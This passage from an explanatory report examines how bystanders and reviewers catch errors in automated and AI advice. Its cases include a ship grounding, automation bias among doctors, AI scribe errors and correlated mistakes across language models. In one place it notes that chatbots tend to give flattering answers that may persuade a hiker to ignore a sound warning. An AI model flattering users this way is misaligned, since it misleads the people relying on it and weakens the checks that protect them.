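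The receiver gave a one-second chirp, about as loud as a wristwatch alarm, and showed the letters "DR" on a small screen. The receiver was in the chart room, behind the main console, and no officer noticed the change for more than 34 hours. By then the ship was 17 miles off its route and heading for the shoals east of Nantucket.

The routine checks all depended on the same faulty estimate. Officers marked the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, but they copied it from the GPS. An alarm compared the GPS position with the autopilot's own estimate, but both now came from the same compass and speed readings, so they agreed. A separate radio navigation system, Loran-C, could have exposed the error, but the second officer, who had the last watch, regarded it as a backup and did not use it to check the GPS.

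During the evening of 10 June, people on and near the ship saw several signs that it was in the wrong place:

| Time | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 6:45 p.m. | A buoy appeared on radar where the chief officer expected the first buoy of the Boston shipping lanes | He could not see it in the glare and assumed it was the right one |
| From 8:30 p.m. | Lookouts reported a yellow light, then several high red lights | The second officer acknowledged the reports and did nothing |
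| 8:42 p.m. | Fishing boats began radioing a "cruise boat" | No officer is known to have answered |
| 9:45 p.m. | The second officer had not seen the next buoy | He told the captain that he had |
| Soon after 10:10 p.m. | A lookout reported blue and white water dead ahead | The second officer acknowledged the report and did nothing |
| 10:25 p.m. | The ship ran aground | |

The accident injured nobody but cost about $7 million. The first buoy probably marked a wreck. The red lights were on radio towers on Nantucket, which are not normally visible from the shipping lanes.

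The second officer could have discovered the error by switching his radar from a six-mile range to a 12-mile range, which would have shown Nantucket. When the ship lurched a few minutes before the grounding, the captain ran to the bridge, switched on the other radar at 12 miles and saw the island. He ordered a hard turn, but the ship struck the shoal before the helmsman could respond.

The map display showed the ship within 200 metres of its planned track, and the system had worked well for more than three years. The second officer told the captain he had seen the buoy. He said he did so because the GPS showed the ship on track and "perhaps the radar did not reflect the buoy". Whaley and Kelly say an operator's mistake can persist in this way, when the operator explains away new evidence. The NTSB concluded that the officers were in effect "sailing the map display".

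Overreliance on the display was only part of the cause. The second officer had joined the ship six weeks earlier and had never used such a system, and the company had given its officers no formal training on it. His false report also denied the captain a chance to investigate.

### The fishermen's radio call

The lookouts had a duty to report what they saw, so they were part of the ship's formal oversight, but the fishermen were bystanders. One of them had watched the ship on radar for half an hour, and he and a man on another boat agreed in Portuguese that it was in the wrong place. They noticed the error an hour and 43 minutes before the grounding, in plenty of time to prevent it.

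However, they never said so in a language that the ship's officers were likely to understand. In English, one boat called for the "cruise boat", and the other twice called "the cruise boat" at a particular latitude and longitude. Somebody broke in to say the channel was for distress calls and asked them to switch to another. After four minutes, one fisherman said in Portuguese that perhaps nobody on the bridge was paying attention, and the two said goodbye.

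The fishermen later said they had meant to tell the ship that large cruise ships did not usually go there. But their English calls conveyed no urgency, and the NTSB considered it reasonable that the second officer did not respond. The investigators could not establish whether he was listening to the channel, which the rules required. A company spokesperson said he might have been the person who interrupted, but the investigators could not confirm that either.

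This check therefore failed mainly at the speaking stage. Even so, the fishermen gave a position in their call that would have revealed the error to anyone who knew it was the Royal Majesty's. But an officer who trusted the display would have thought they were calling another ship, 17 miles away. Similarly, a hiker who has unknowingly taken the north trail may hear that a bridge on that trail is down and walk on, because she thinks the warning is for other people.

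### When it is reasonable to ignore a warning

The more reliable a machine is, the less likely it is that any one warning against it is right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ship's display is badly wrong on one night in 1,000, and that lookouts are 50 times as likely to report a strange light on such a night as on a normal one. Before a report, the odds that the display is wrong are 1 to 999. After it, they are 50 to 999, which is a chance of about 5%. An officer who trusts the display despite the report will be right about 95% of the time.

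But a second, independent sign of the same strength raises the chance to 71%, and a third to more than 99%. The second officer had at least three signs before the lookout reported the discoloured water. An officer who compares each sign separately with the display can dismiss them all, although together they make it almost certain that the display is wrong. Real signs are rarely fully independent, so these figures are somewhat too high, but the evidence still accumulates. Even a 5% chance of running aground would have justified changing the radar's range.

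Similar reasoning applies to AI advice. If advisers improve and bystanders don't, a growing share of the people who contradict the advice will be wrong, and planners should heed them less often. A fall in h, the chance that a planner heeds a warning, can therefore be a sensible response to better advice. The fall does harm when planners dismiss sound warnings along with poor ones, or don't bother to check. A hiker who doubts the clerk's story about snow can call the mountain hut instead of choosing between him and her phone.

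### Measuring the weight of advice

In a typical experiment on advice, a participant makes a numerical estimate, hears someone else's and then gives a final answer. Researchers calculate the weight of advice as

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

For example, a hiker expects a walk to take five hours, a hotel clerk tells her it will take eight, and she settles on six. The weight is (6 − 5) / (8 − 5), or 0.33, because she moved a third of the way towards the clerk's estimate. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored him, 0.5 would mean she averaged the two estimates, and 1 would mean she adopted his.

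The measure is unreliable when the two estimates are close together. If the clerk had said 5.1 hours and the hiker had settled on six, the weight would be 10. Researchers therefore often exclude cases with small gaps and count any weight above 1 as 1.

An average weight can also hide how many people change their plans. An average of 0.33 could mean that every hiker moves a third of the way toward the clerk's figure, or that one in three adopts it and the others ignore it. If only seven hours of daylight remain, every hiker in the first case still expects to finish in time and sets out, while a third of those in the second case stay behind. Bystander checks depend on such yes-or-no decisions, so the weight of advice is only a rough guide to how often planners heed warnings.

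### AI advice against human advice

Early research found both reluctance to rely on algorithms and a preference for their advice. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, trace the work on reluctance to Dietvorst and colleagues (2015), who studied "algorithm aversion", the tendency to rely less on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. But in six experiments for *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. The tasks included estimating a number from an image and forecasting how popular songs would be.

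Both findings can be true if people start out trusting algorithms and lose that trust when they see errors. A hiker may never have caught her chatbot in a mistake, because hikers often discover bad advice about a pass only once they are on it. The clerk may therefore shake her trust more by pointing to something visibly wrong on her screen, such as a bus that stopped running in September, than by disagreeing with the route.

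Logg and colleagues also found that the preference for algorithms weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals who regularly made forecasts relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, which made them less accurate. An experienced mountaineer may therefore be less likely to follow a chatbot into danger, but also more likely to dismiss it when it is right.

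Recent studies show that people often prefer AI advice to human advice. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), experts compared language models' answers with the most popular Reddit replies to requests for advice about well-being. They ranked the models' answers higher for effectiveness and warmth, and were more willing to seek advice from the models again. Human replies could compete after subtle polishing, so part of the models' advantage came from how they presented the advice. A hotel clerk's warning may be at a disadvantage because the clerk has no time to polish it.

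People's preference is less clear when they choose an adviser in the abstract. *In Praise of Computation* reports that people were about equally divided between a human and an algorithm across a range of settings. Many moved towards the algorithm after learning something about it, but many others did not.

People can also like an adviser without doing what it recommends. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked participants how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity, knowing that the winner's decision would be carried out. Some first discussed the decision in a live chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. The researchers told them truthfully which kind of adviser they had.

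Participants rated the chatbot as much more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, by about nine-tenths of a standard deviation on each measure. But those who talked to the chatbot planned to give an average of £25.80, compared with £28.30 for those who talked to a person and £30.40 for those who received no advice. None of these differences was statistically significant.

One explanation is that human and chatbot advisers recommended nearly the same amount, about £36, when they named one. Only 64% of the participants with a human adviser believed that they had one, although the main results were the same among those who did. The experiment also provides little evidence about warnings, because the advisers rarely gave any. The chatbot never openly challenged a participant's plan, and human advisers did so in only 3% of conversations. If strangers rarely object even when their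 task is to give advice, a clerk without that task may object even less often.

Experiments have also found little difference in how much people change their beliefs after human and AI advice. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reanalysed data collected by Vodrahalli and colleagues, whose participants reported a belief, received advice labelled as human or AI, and reported their belief again. Their beliefs changed by similar amounts under the two labels.

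Liu and Sinchaisri had 69 people on a university course play city managers and forecast, for instance, how many applications a grant programme would receive. The researchers wrote all the advice beforehand and presented it as coming from a city's AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert. The results depend on how they are calculated:

| Supposed source | Average weight of advice | Weight fitted to all forecasts together |
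|---|---|---|
| City's AI system | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Personal AI assistant | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Human expert | 0.44 | 0.55 |

The human expert ranks first by one method and ties for last by the other. The fitted weights have wide, overlapping margins of error, and participants saw the sources in a fixed order with different tasks, so the numbers do not show that people trust any of the three more than the others.

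Even if planners trust people and AI equally, AI advice could weaken a warning by adding support for the planner's view. The personal assistant's recommendation had a fitted weight of 0.55 when it was the only adviser, but 0.28 when participants also saw a recommendation from the city's system. With both recommendations, the weights were 0.37 on the city's system and 0.35 on participants' own first forecast.

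Suppose a clerk's advice lost weight in the same way. The hiker expects a five-hour walk, and the clerk tells her it will take eight. If she gives the clerk's estimate a weight of 0.55, she revises her own to about 6.7 hours. If a chatbot has also told her five hours and the clerk's weight falls to 0.28, she revises it to only 5.8. With six and a half hours of daylight left, she would stay behind in the first case and set out in the second. This example extrapolates from two AI systems to a person and a chatbot, a combination Liu and Sinchaisri did not test.

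People do not follow AI advice blindly. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), an experiment on choosing pension investments, 81% of participants revised their portfolios after receiving an AI recommendation, but on the whole they moved only part of the way towards it. Those who wrongly believed their own portfolio was clearly better changed it as much as others did, but less of the change was towards the AI's recommendation. Everyone received AI advice, so the experiment does not show whether a human adviser would have moved them further.

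### Doctors who received wrong suggestions

Medical experiments have tested whether experts can resist wrong advice from a machine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

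| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |

Experience helped a lot, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The 11 inexperienced readers had spent an average of five months interpreting mammograms, according to Diagnostic Imaging. Many people who plan a hike with a chatbot have spent less time than that in the mountains and have no comparable training.

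The table compares right suggestions with wrong ones, so it does not show how well the radiologists would have done without AI. Some of the gap exists because correct suggestions helped them. The radiologists also did not simply copy the system. The inexperienced ones gave a wrong rating in about a fifth of the cases where the suggestion was right. They scored about 62% across all 40 mammograms, and would have scored 70% by accepting every suggestion.

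As Sánchez points out, the system was simulated, its error rate was far above that of systems in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the ratings. The error rate strongly affects the readers' overall score. If 5% of the suggestions had been wrong instead of 30%, inexperienced readers behaving the same way would have scored about 77% overall.

An AI can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors.

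*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that tested whether errors in AI advice mislead doctors who have been trained to evaluate it critically. The 44 doctors, all in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included this training. In 2025 they diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o and conventional references. For a randomly chosen half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

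Doctors who received only unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those who received some flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. That average includes the three cases without planted errors. If the errors did not affect scores in those cases, they lowered scores in the other three by an average of about 28 points.

NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the doctors chose to consult ChatGPT. The trial shows that a 20-hour course did not make these doctors immune to bad advice. Untrained doctors might have done worse, but the trial did not include an untrained group.

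Sánchez cites an experiment in which doctors received the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases, which supports the view that people have trouble resisting wrong advice whether it comes from a machine or a person.

### A human warning against machine advice

The radiologists, like the doctors in Pakistan, had to find the machine's error themselves, using an image or their own knowledge, with no colleague to tell them it was wrong. A bystander finds the error for the planner, who then has to decide whom to believe. The camper on Shasta who cited ChatGPT to the rangers faced that choice, but one case doesn't show how people usually decide.

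AI advice could make people either more or less willing to listen to a bystander's warning. A planner may assume that a chatbot has more information than a hotel clerk. But a hiker who got her route from a chatbot in ten seconds may be less attached to it than one who spent three evenings with a map, and she can change her mind without admitting that she made a mistake. The clerk can also answer questions and describe what he has seen, which may make him more convincing than the chatbot's text.

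An experiment could settle this by giving everyone the same flawed plan and varying only where it came from. Participants would prepare for a simulated day hike and be paid based on whether they got back safely. Some would get the route from a chatbot and others from a guidebook. A third group would work it out themselves from materials that made the same route the obvious choice. An actor playing a hotel clerk would then tell them that the pass was under snow. The researchers would record who changed the route, who checked the claim and who did neither.

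Some participants should receive a false warning about a sound route. If every warning were true, a person who believes everything a stranger says would appear to judge warnings well. The researchers could also vary the clerk's wording. "I wouldn't go that way" gives the hiker little to weigh against her phone's advice, while "two guests turned back at the snow yesterday" gives her a fact to check. The fishermen's call shows that a correct observation can easily fail to come across as a warning.

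If 60% of the guidebook group heeded a sound warning and 45% of the chatbot group did, researchers would need about 170 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The difference would be worth detecting because, in the earlier invented example, lowering the chance that a planner heeds a warning from 60% to 45% cuts the share of bad plans that three bystanders catch from 33% to 26%, even if people talk, notice and speak up as much as before.

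Some participants should also be free to return to the chatbot after the warning, since real hikers can. A hiker who types in what the clerk told her may learn that he is right. But chatbots tend to give flattering answers, so if she asks whether her route is still fine, the reply may persuade her to ignore him.

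## How bystanders lose skill, posts and independence

A hotel clerk can warn a hiker about snow on a pass only if he knows it is there. In the opening example, the clerk knew because another guest had told him the night before. AI advice could make a clerk less likely to catch an error even if hikers are as willing as ever to discuss their plans. He may know less because he gets less practice, or the hotel may replace him with a check-in screen. Or he may keep his job but look up the pass on the same chatbot that planned the route.

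### Skill after routine AI use

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from a study of colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspected growths on the screen, and trials have found that doctors detect more with this help. As Sánchez describes, Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such a system. When the doctors worked without AI, the share of examinations in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% in the three months before the system was introduced (795 examinations) to 22.4% in the three months after (648 examinations).

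Chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall, since the margin of error runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The weakness is the before-and-after design. Nobody assigned patients at random, so those examined without AI in the second period may have had fewer adenomas, for example if doctors tended to switch the AI on for patients at higher risk. The odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after statistical adjustment, but adjustment can only account for recorded differences. Sánchez also mentions seasonal variation and general trends over time.

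A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp 5 mm or more across:

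| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After adjustment for differences between patients, they did about as well once it was removed as they had at the start, so they seem neither to have learned from it nor to have lost skill. The experienced doctors' results hardly changed at any stage.

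Both studies may be right. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI before the last measurement, while the Polish doctors were still using it in other examinations. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. If so, the Polish study is closer to a bystander's situation, because a clerk who relies on a chatbot all week will still be using it when a hiker mentions a pass.

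The Norwegian trial could also have missed a real loss. For the experienced doctors, its margin of error includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, which is nearly as large as the Polish one. Those doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. The inexperienced doctors were still learning, and their first and last phases were about 17 months apart on average, so ordinary improvement could have hidden some deskilling. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

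If relying on AI lowered bystanders' chance of seeing an error by about 21%, the same proportion as in Poland, detection in the earlier invented example would fall from 0.5 to 0.39. Three bystanders would then catch 27% of bad plans instead of 33%. That loss is modest, but the comparison is loose because the doctors were searching moving images for small growths, whereas the clerk has to remember what he knows about a pass. His knowledge also goes out of date within days unless people keep telling him about the conditions.

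### Inuit wayfinding and GPS

Local knowledge can also disappear because the next generation never learns it. In *Satellite Culture* (2005), Claudio Aporta and Eric Higgs described how GPS receivers were changing travel among Inuit hunters around Igloolik, in the Canadian Arctic. Experienced hunters could find their way by the wind, the stars, landmarks and the hard snowdrifts left by the prevailing wind. They had learned this over years of travelling with older people. A traveller with a GPS receiver can get a position and a direction without any of this knowledge.

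Aporta and Higgs saw benefits as well as harms in the receivers. GPS is a great help in fog, and an experienced hunter can use it alongside older methods. The danger is greater for young hunters who learn to travel with a receiver from the start, because they have little to fall back on if it fails in the cold.

The loss could affect their companions too. A hunter who understands sea ice may notice that the straight line on someone else's screen crosses a dangerous stretch, but one who has only ever followed a screen probably would not.

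GPS was only one of several changes. Inuit families had already moved into permanent settlements, children spent much of the year at school, and snowmobiles had largely replaced dog teams. All of this left young people less time to learn from older hunters on the land. The study describes a community and doesn't count errors, so it can't show how often companions corrected each other's routes before or after GPS.

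### Transcriptionists and dictated notes

Sometimes the person who would have noticed an error loses the job that let them see it. Medical transcriptionists are an example. When speech recognition software transcribes a doctor's dictated note, a transcriptionist can check the text against the recording and correct it before the doctor signs it. This is formal oversight of the wording, because the transcriptionist has a duty to get the words right.

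Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, measured what each step contributed. They carefully transcribed the recordings of 217 notes that 144 doctors had dictated in 2016 at hospitals in two American health systems, then compared each transcript with the three versions of the note. They called an error clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone read the note and so affect the patient's care.

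| Version of the note | Errors per 100 words | Clinically significant errors | Notes with at least one such error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software's text | 7.4 | 468 | 63.6% |
| After the transcriptionist | 0.4 | 41 | 14.7% |
| After the doctor signed | 0.3 | 21 | 7.8% |

Some of the software's mistakes were dangerous. It replaced Rapamune, which suppresses the immune system, with verapamil, a heart drug. It changed "the patient disagreed" to "the patient did agree" in a sentence about a recommendation, and it dropped three drugs from a list of allergies.

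Transcriptionists removed about 91% of the clinically significant errors, and the doctors' review removed about half of the rest, leaving 21 in the signed notes. If doctors working alone had also removed only half, about 240 would have remained. The actual number would be lower, because the errors that reached the doctors were ones a professional had already missed, and doctors would surely catch a larger share of the obvious ones.

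However, doctors might catch far fewer errors than the transcriptionists did. When transcriptionists could not make out a word, they left a blank for the doctor to fill in. Sixteen of the 217 signed notes still contained these blanks, and in three cases the missing word was clinically significant. Half of the notes waited about a day or longer for a signature, by which time a doctor may no longer remember exactly what was said. Zhou and colleagues also cite a study of breast imaging reports that found major errors in 23% of those made with speech recognition and 4% of those dictated conventionally.

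By 2018 many hospitals were moving to systems in which doctors dictate straight into the record and correct the text themselves. Zhou and colleagues warned that this could increase errors if doctors could not review their notes adequately. A hospital that switches can count the wages it saves, but it will not see the errors transcriptionists would have caught unless somebody checks the notes against the recordings.

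### Errors in AI-written notes

AI scribes do more than speech recognition, because they write the note from the audio of a consultation and so also select what to include. A scribe records a plan instead of recommending one, but its mistakes can still change what the next doctor does.

In July and August 2024, 31 doctors at the University of California, Davis used an AI scribe to draft 7,545 notes and assessed 356 of them for errors. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18% of the assessed notes left out something the doctor would have included and 11.5% contained something invented. The doctors judged that 5.3% contained an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. One note included an instruction to start taking aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan, and another wrongly listed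 the patient as having diabetes.

The supplier provided editing data for 960 notes, and the doctors left 14.9% of these unchanged. If doctors were as likely to leave a wrong note unedited as a correct one, about 60 of the 7,545 notes would have entered the record with a potentially serious error. The true number is probably lower, since a doctor who notices a false diagnosis of diabetes will presumably delete it. But the doctors in the pilot were the only people checking for errors, so any they overlooked are missing from the 5.3%.

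Surveys suggest that users now routinely correct AI output. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey that included 141 British general practitioners who used AI for their notes, 44% said they found errors in 10–30% of their notes. About half described the errors as insignificant or minor. While 41% corrected nearly every note, 16% corrected a tenth or fewer. Some of the 16% may have had better notes, but some may have read them less carefully.

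Whether an error is caught can depend on who checks the work. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 AI-drafted discharge notes, one of which described a splint and a dressing that the patient had never received. Five of the six doctors who worked from that draft removed the invented treatment, but the least experienced doctor left it in. The audit also found six omissions. When the doctors wrote notes on those cases by hand, they left out the same items 58% of the time, so many of the omissions were probably unimportant.

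Omissions are harder to catch than inventions because the reader has to notice something that isn't there. They are also common. In *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, all six products tested left out words or information at least once. If a note leaves out an allergy, a transcriptionist can hear the patient mention it on the recording, but a doctor skimming the fluent note that evening has to remember that the patient mentioned it.

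Official approval has not guaranteed accuracy either. In May 2026 Ontario's auditor general published tests of 20 AI scribes on simulated consultations. Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026) reports that 12 recorded a different drug from the one prescribed. Nine made up information and added steps to the treatment plan, such as blood tests that nobody had mentioned. These are counts of products that made a mistake at least once, so they don't show how often notes are wrong.

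Newer designs may do considerably better. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* describes a scribe that could see as well as hear simulated interviews about patients' medicines. It got 46 of 2,160 details wrong, or about 2%, and only ten of the errors were omissions. The other errors included a serious one, in which the scribe recorded a patient with a prawn allergy as having no known allergies.

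None of these studies compared an AI scribe with a transcriptionist working on the same consultations. Many doctors who now have an AI scribe previously typed their own notes, so the scribe did not replace a transcriptionist. In an earlier study by Zhou's group, typed notes had about 0.45 errors per 100 words, close to the rate in notes that a transcriptionist had corrected. The main risk for doctors who typed their own notes is that they will check the scribe's notes less carefully than they wrote their own.

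### What officers checked before Robodebt

The largest known failure of this type, Robodebt, involved decisions rather than advice. This Australian government scheme for recovering welfare overpayments ran from the mid-2010s until 2019 and used simple automated rules, not the kind of AI behind chatbots.

The government had long compared the income welfare recipients declared with their tax records. Before Robodebt, a compliance officer examined each mismatch the department pursued. The officer could contact the person or ask an employer for payslips showing the person's earnings for each fortnight. The fortnightly figures mattered because benefits depended on them, and the tax records gave only a total for the year.

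The automated system removed most of this work. It asked people to explain the mismatch themselves, and if they supplied no other evidence, it divided their annual income evenly across the fortnights. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost their job and correctly claimed benefits for the second half. Averaging assigns them A$1,000 for every fortnight, including the 13 in which they earned nothing, so they appear to owe money. An officer with the payslips would have seen the mistake immediately.

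Removing the officers also let the department pursue far more people. It had started about 20,000 reviews a year under the old process, and it started about 20,000 a week at the new system's peak. In 2021 a federal judge, Bernard Murphy, found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

The loss of the officers was only part of the cause, because the method was unlawful however many officers there were. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging did not fit the law, and a royal commission strongly criticised the responsible officials and ministers in 2023. But requiring an officer to look at payslips before claiming a debt would have exposed many false debts, and the slow pace of that work would have limited how many people the method could harm.

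Unlike a person who receives a false debt notice, a hiker whose hotel has replaced its clerk with a check-in screen may not know that anything is wrong until she reaches the snow that a clerk might have warned her about.

### When the clerk consults the same model

Even a clerk who keeps his job and his skill may stop being an independent check. Suppose the hiker's chatbot wrongly tells her the pass is open because it relied on an out-of-date web page. She mentions the pass to the clerk, who isn't sure, so he asks a chatbot on the hotel's computer. If it is the same model or a similar one, it may make the same mistake. If it does, the clerk tells her the pass is open, and she sets off with more confidence than if she had spoken to nobody.

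The nurse in the San Francisco overdose was in a similar position, since the approvals that reassured her all rested on one mistyped entry.

The earlier formula for several bystanders assumed that they failed independently. Let q be the chance that all of them share the adviser's error, so that none of them can see it. If they otherwise behave as before, the share of bad plans that they intercept is

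(1 − q) × [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ]

In the invented example, three independent bystanders catch 33% of bad plans. If there is a 40% chance that all three share the adviser's error, they catch 0.6 × 33%, or 20%. By the break-even condition, the adviser would then have to prevent about 17% of bad plans. If people also talk to each other half as often, interceptions fall from 18% to 11%, and the adviser would have to prevent about 25%.

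Asking more people helps less when they may all make the same mistake. In the example, ten independent bystanders would catch 74% of bad plans, but only 44% if there is a 40% chance that they all share an error. Even 1,000 bystanders could not catch more than 60%, because in the other 40% of cases they would all believe the same false thing.

### How often models make the same mistake

The 40% figure is invented, but researchers have measured how often language models are wrong together. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On a second set of questions, most with ten options, the researchers tested 349 models.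 When pairs of models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

Models from the same company were more alike, but using models from different companies did not fully prevent shared mistakes. More accurate models had more mistakes in common, even when their companies and designs differed.

Shared mistakes matter because disagreement can warn people that an answer is wrong. If the hiker's chatbot answers that the pass is open all year and the clerk's answers that it opens only in July, one of them must be wrong, and the hiker may phone the mountain hut. If both answer that it is open all year, she has no reason to phone. Kim and colleagues found a related problem when they used one model to grade others. The grader overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

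Newer tests still find that models tend to make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 had the correct answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the majority outvoted the correct models on some of them. A hiker who asks several chatbots and follows the majority could miss a correct warning in the same way.

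Multiple-choice questions may exaggerate agreement, since many models can pick the same tempting wrong option. But models also fail together when they have to produce their own answers. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave competition mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%. That was more than twice the rate predicted from how often pairs of models failed together, although 17 problems is too few for a precise estimate. Measuring only pairs can therefore underestimate how often a large group of checkers will all fail together.

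Using a different model does help somewhat. In tests where each model made its forecasts separately, *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found an error correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models. A standard formula converts a correlation ρ among n forecasters into an equivalent number of independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

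Ten copies of one model are then worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and ten different models about 2.2. Three copies are worth about 1.3, and three different models about 1.7. So a clerk who uses a different company's chatbot from the hiker's adds more than one who uses the same chatbot, but less than one who knows the pass himself.

### Better models and shared blind spots

Better models make fewer errors, which reduces the number of bad plans. But the errors that remain may be harder for another copy to catch. Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, tested this with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints. Each player secretly followed one of two conventions for hints, and models had to work out from a record of the first rounds which one it was. The table covers players about whom the record contained some evidence:

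| Model | One copy wrong | All three copies wrong | All three wrong if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32% | 16% | 3.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 9% | 0.15% |

Claude Opus 5.5, the stronger model, made about a third as many errors as GPT-5.4-mini, but the chance that all three copies were wrong fell by less than half. When one copy of GPT-5.4-mini misread a player, three other copies all did so 41% of the time, compared with 78% for Opus 5.5. Letting Opus 5.5 reason at much greater length did not make it more accurate, and its copies still failed together.

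If hiking advice behaved like this game, and the three bystanders knew only what copies of the adviser's model told them about the pass, a 78% chance of a shared error would reduce interceptions from 33% to at most 7%. Real clerks know other things, and a card game is weak evidence about advice on snow. The hiker would still be better off with the stronger model, because it would give her fewer bad plans, but its greater accuracy is not a reason to expect a better second opinion from another copy.

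Mixing models made it slightly less common for all three of a player's observers to be wrong. This happened 7.5% of the time with four different Claude models and 9.0% of the time with copies of Opus 5.5, even though the mixed group was less accurate on average.

### Difficult questions and shared errors

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) think that such studies overstate how alike models are, because two models can fail the same questions just because those questions are hard. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, they reanalysed the data that Kim and colleagues had used. When they allowed for the difficulty of each question, much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

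But Jo and colleagues also found that this correction can hide real similarity between models. They measured a question's difficulty by how many models got it wrong. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions in it will look hard, and the method will attribute these failures to difficulty. When the team analysed OpenAI's models alone, they hardly seemed correlated, but more correlation appeared among OpenAI's models as the team added other companies' models to the comparison.

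If the hiker's chatbot and the clerk's chatbot are both wrong about the pass, she walks into the snow whatever the cause. But the cause affects whether the clerk's own judgement is worth keeping. If the question is hard for everyone, such as whether a particular slope will avalanche tomorrow, the clerk would probably have got it wrong without a chatbot. If it is hard only for models, because the news about the pass has not reached the internet, a clerk who asks a chatbot instead of a returning guest has given up a check that would have worked.

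People's errors are not fully independent either, so the 33% in the invented example was already optimistic. Beaumaster and Schrater found that three human forecasters were all wrong about 2.7 times as often as independent forecasters of the same accuracy would have been. Forecasters with the same training shared no more errors than those with different training. But teammates, who could see each other's forecasts, were wrong together about 15% more often than pairs from different teams. The way people were assigned to teams does not rule out other explanations, but the pattern suggests that shared errors may depend more on what people read than on how they learned to think. Clerks in different hotels who all consult one chatbot would similarly share a source.

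It is less clear whether AI has already made people's errors more alike. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Part of that correlation comes from the unpredictability of events, since two forecasters who both say 50% will always be wrong by the same amount. Spiro then looked at 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. The human forecasts had moved towards the models' answers, but Spiro found no clear influence after accounting for the fact that both were moving towards the truth.

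The test was weak. It had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size Spiro estimated, and it used the first forecast recorded after 1 February 2023, when few people had been using chatbots for long. Metaculus forecasters as a group were also much more accurate than any of the three models, so they had little reason to copy the models. A clerk who has never crossed the pass has much more reason to repeat what the chatbot tells him.

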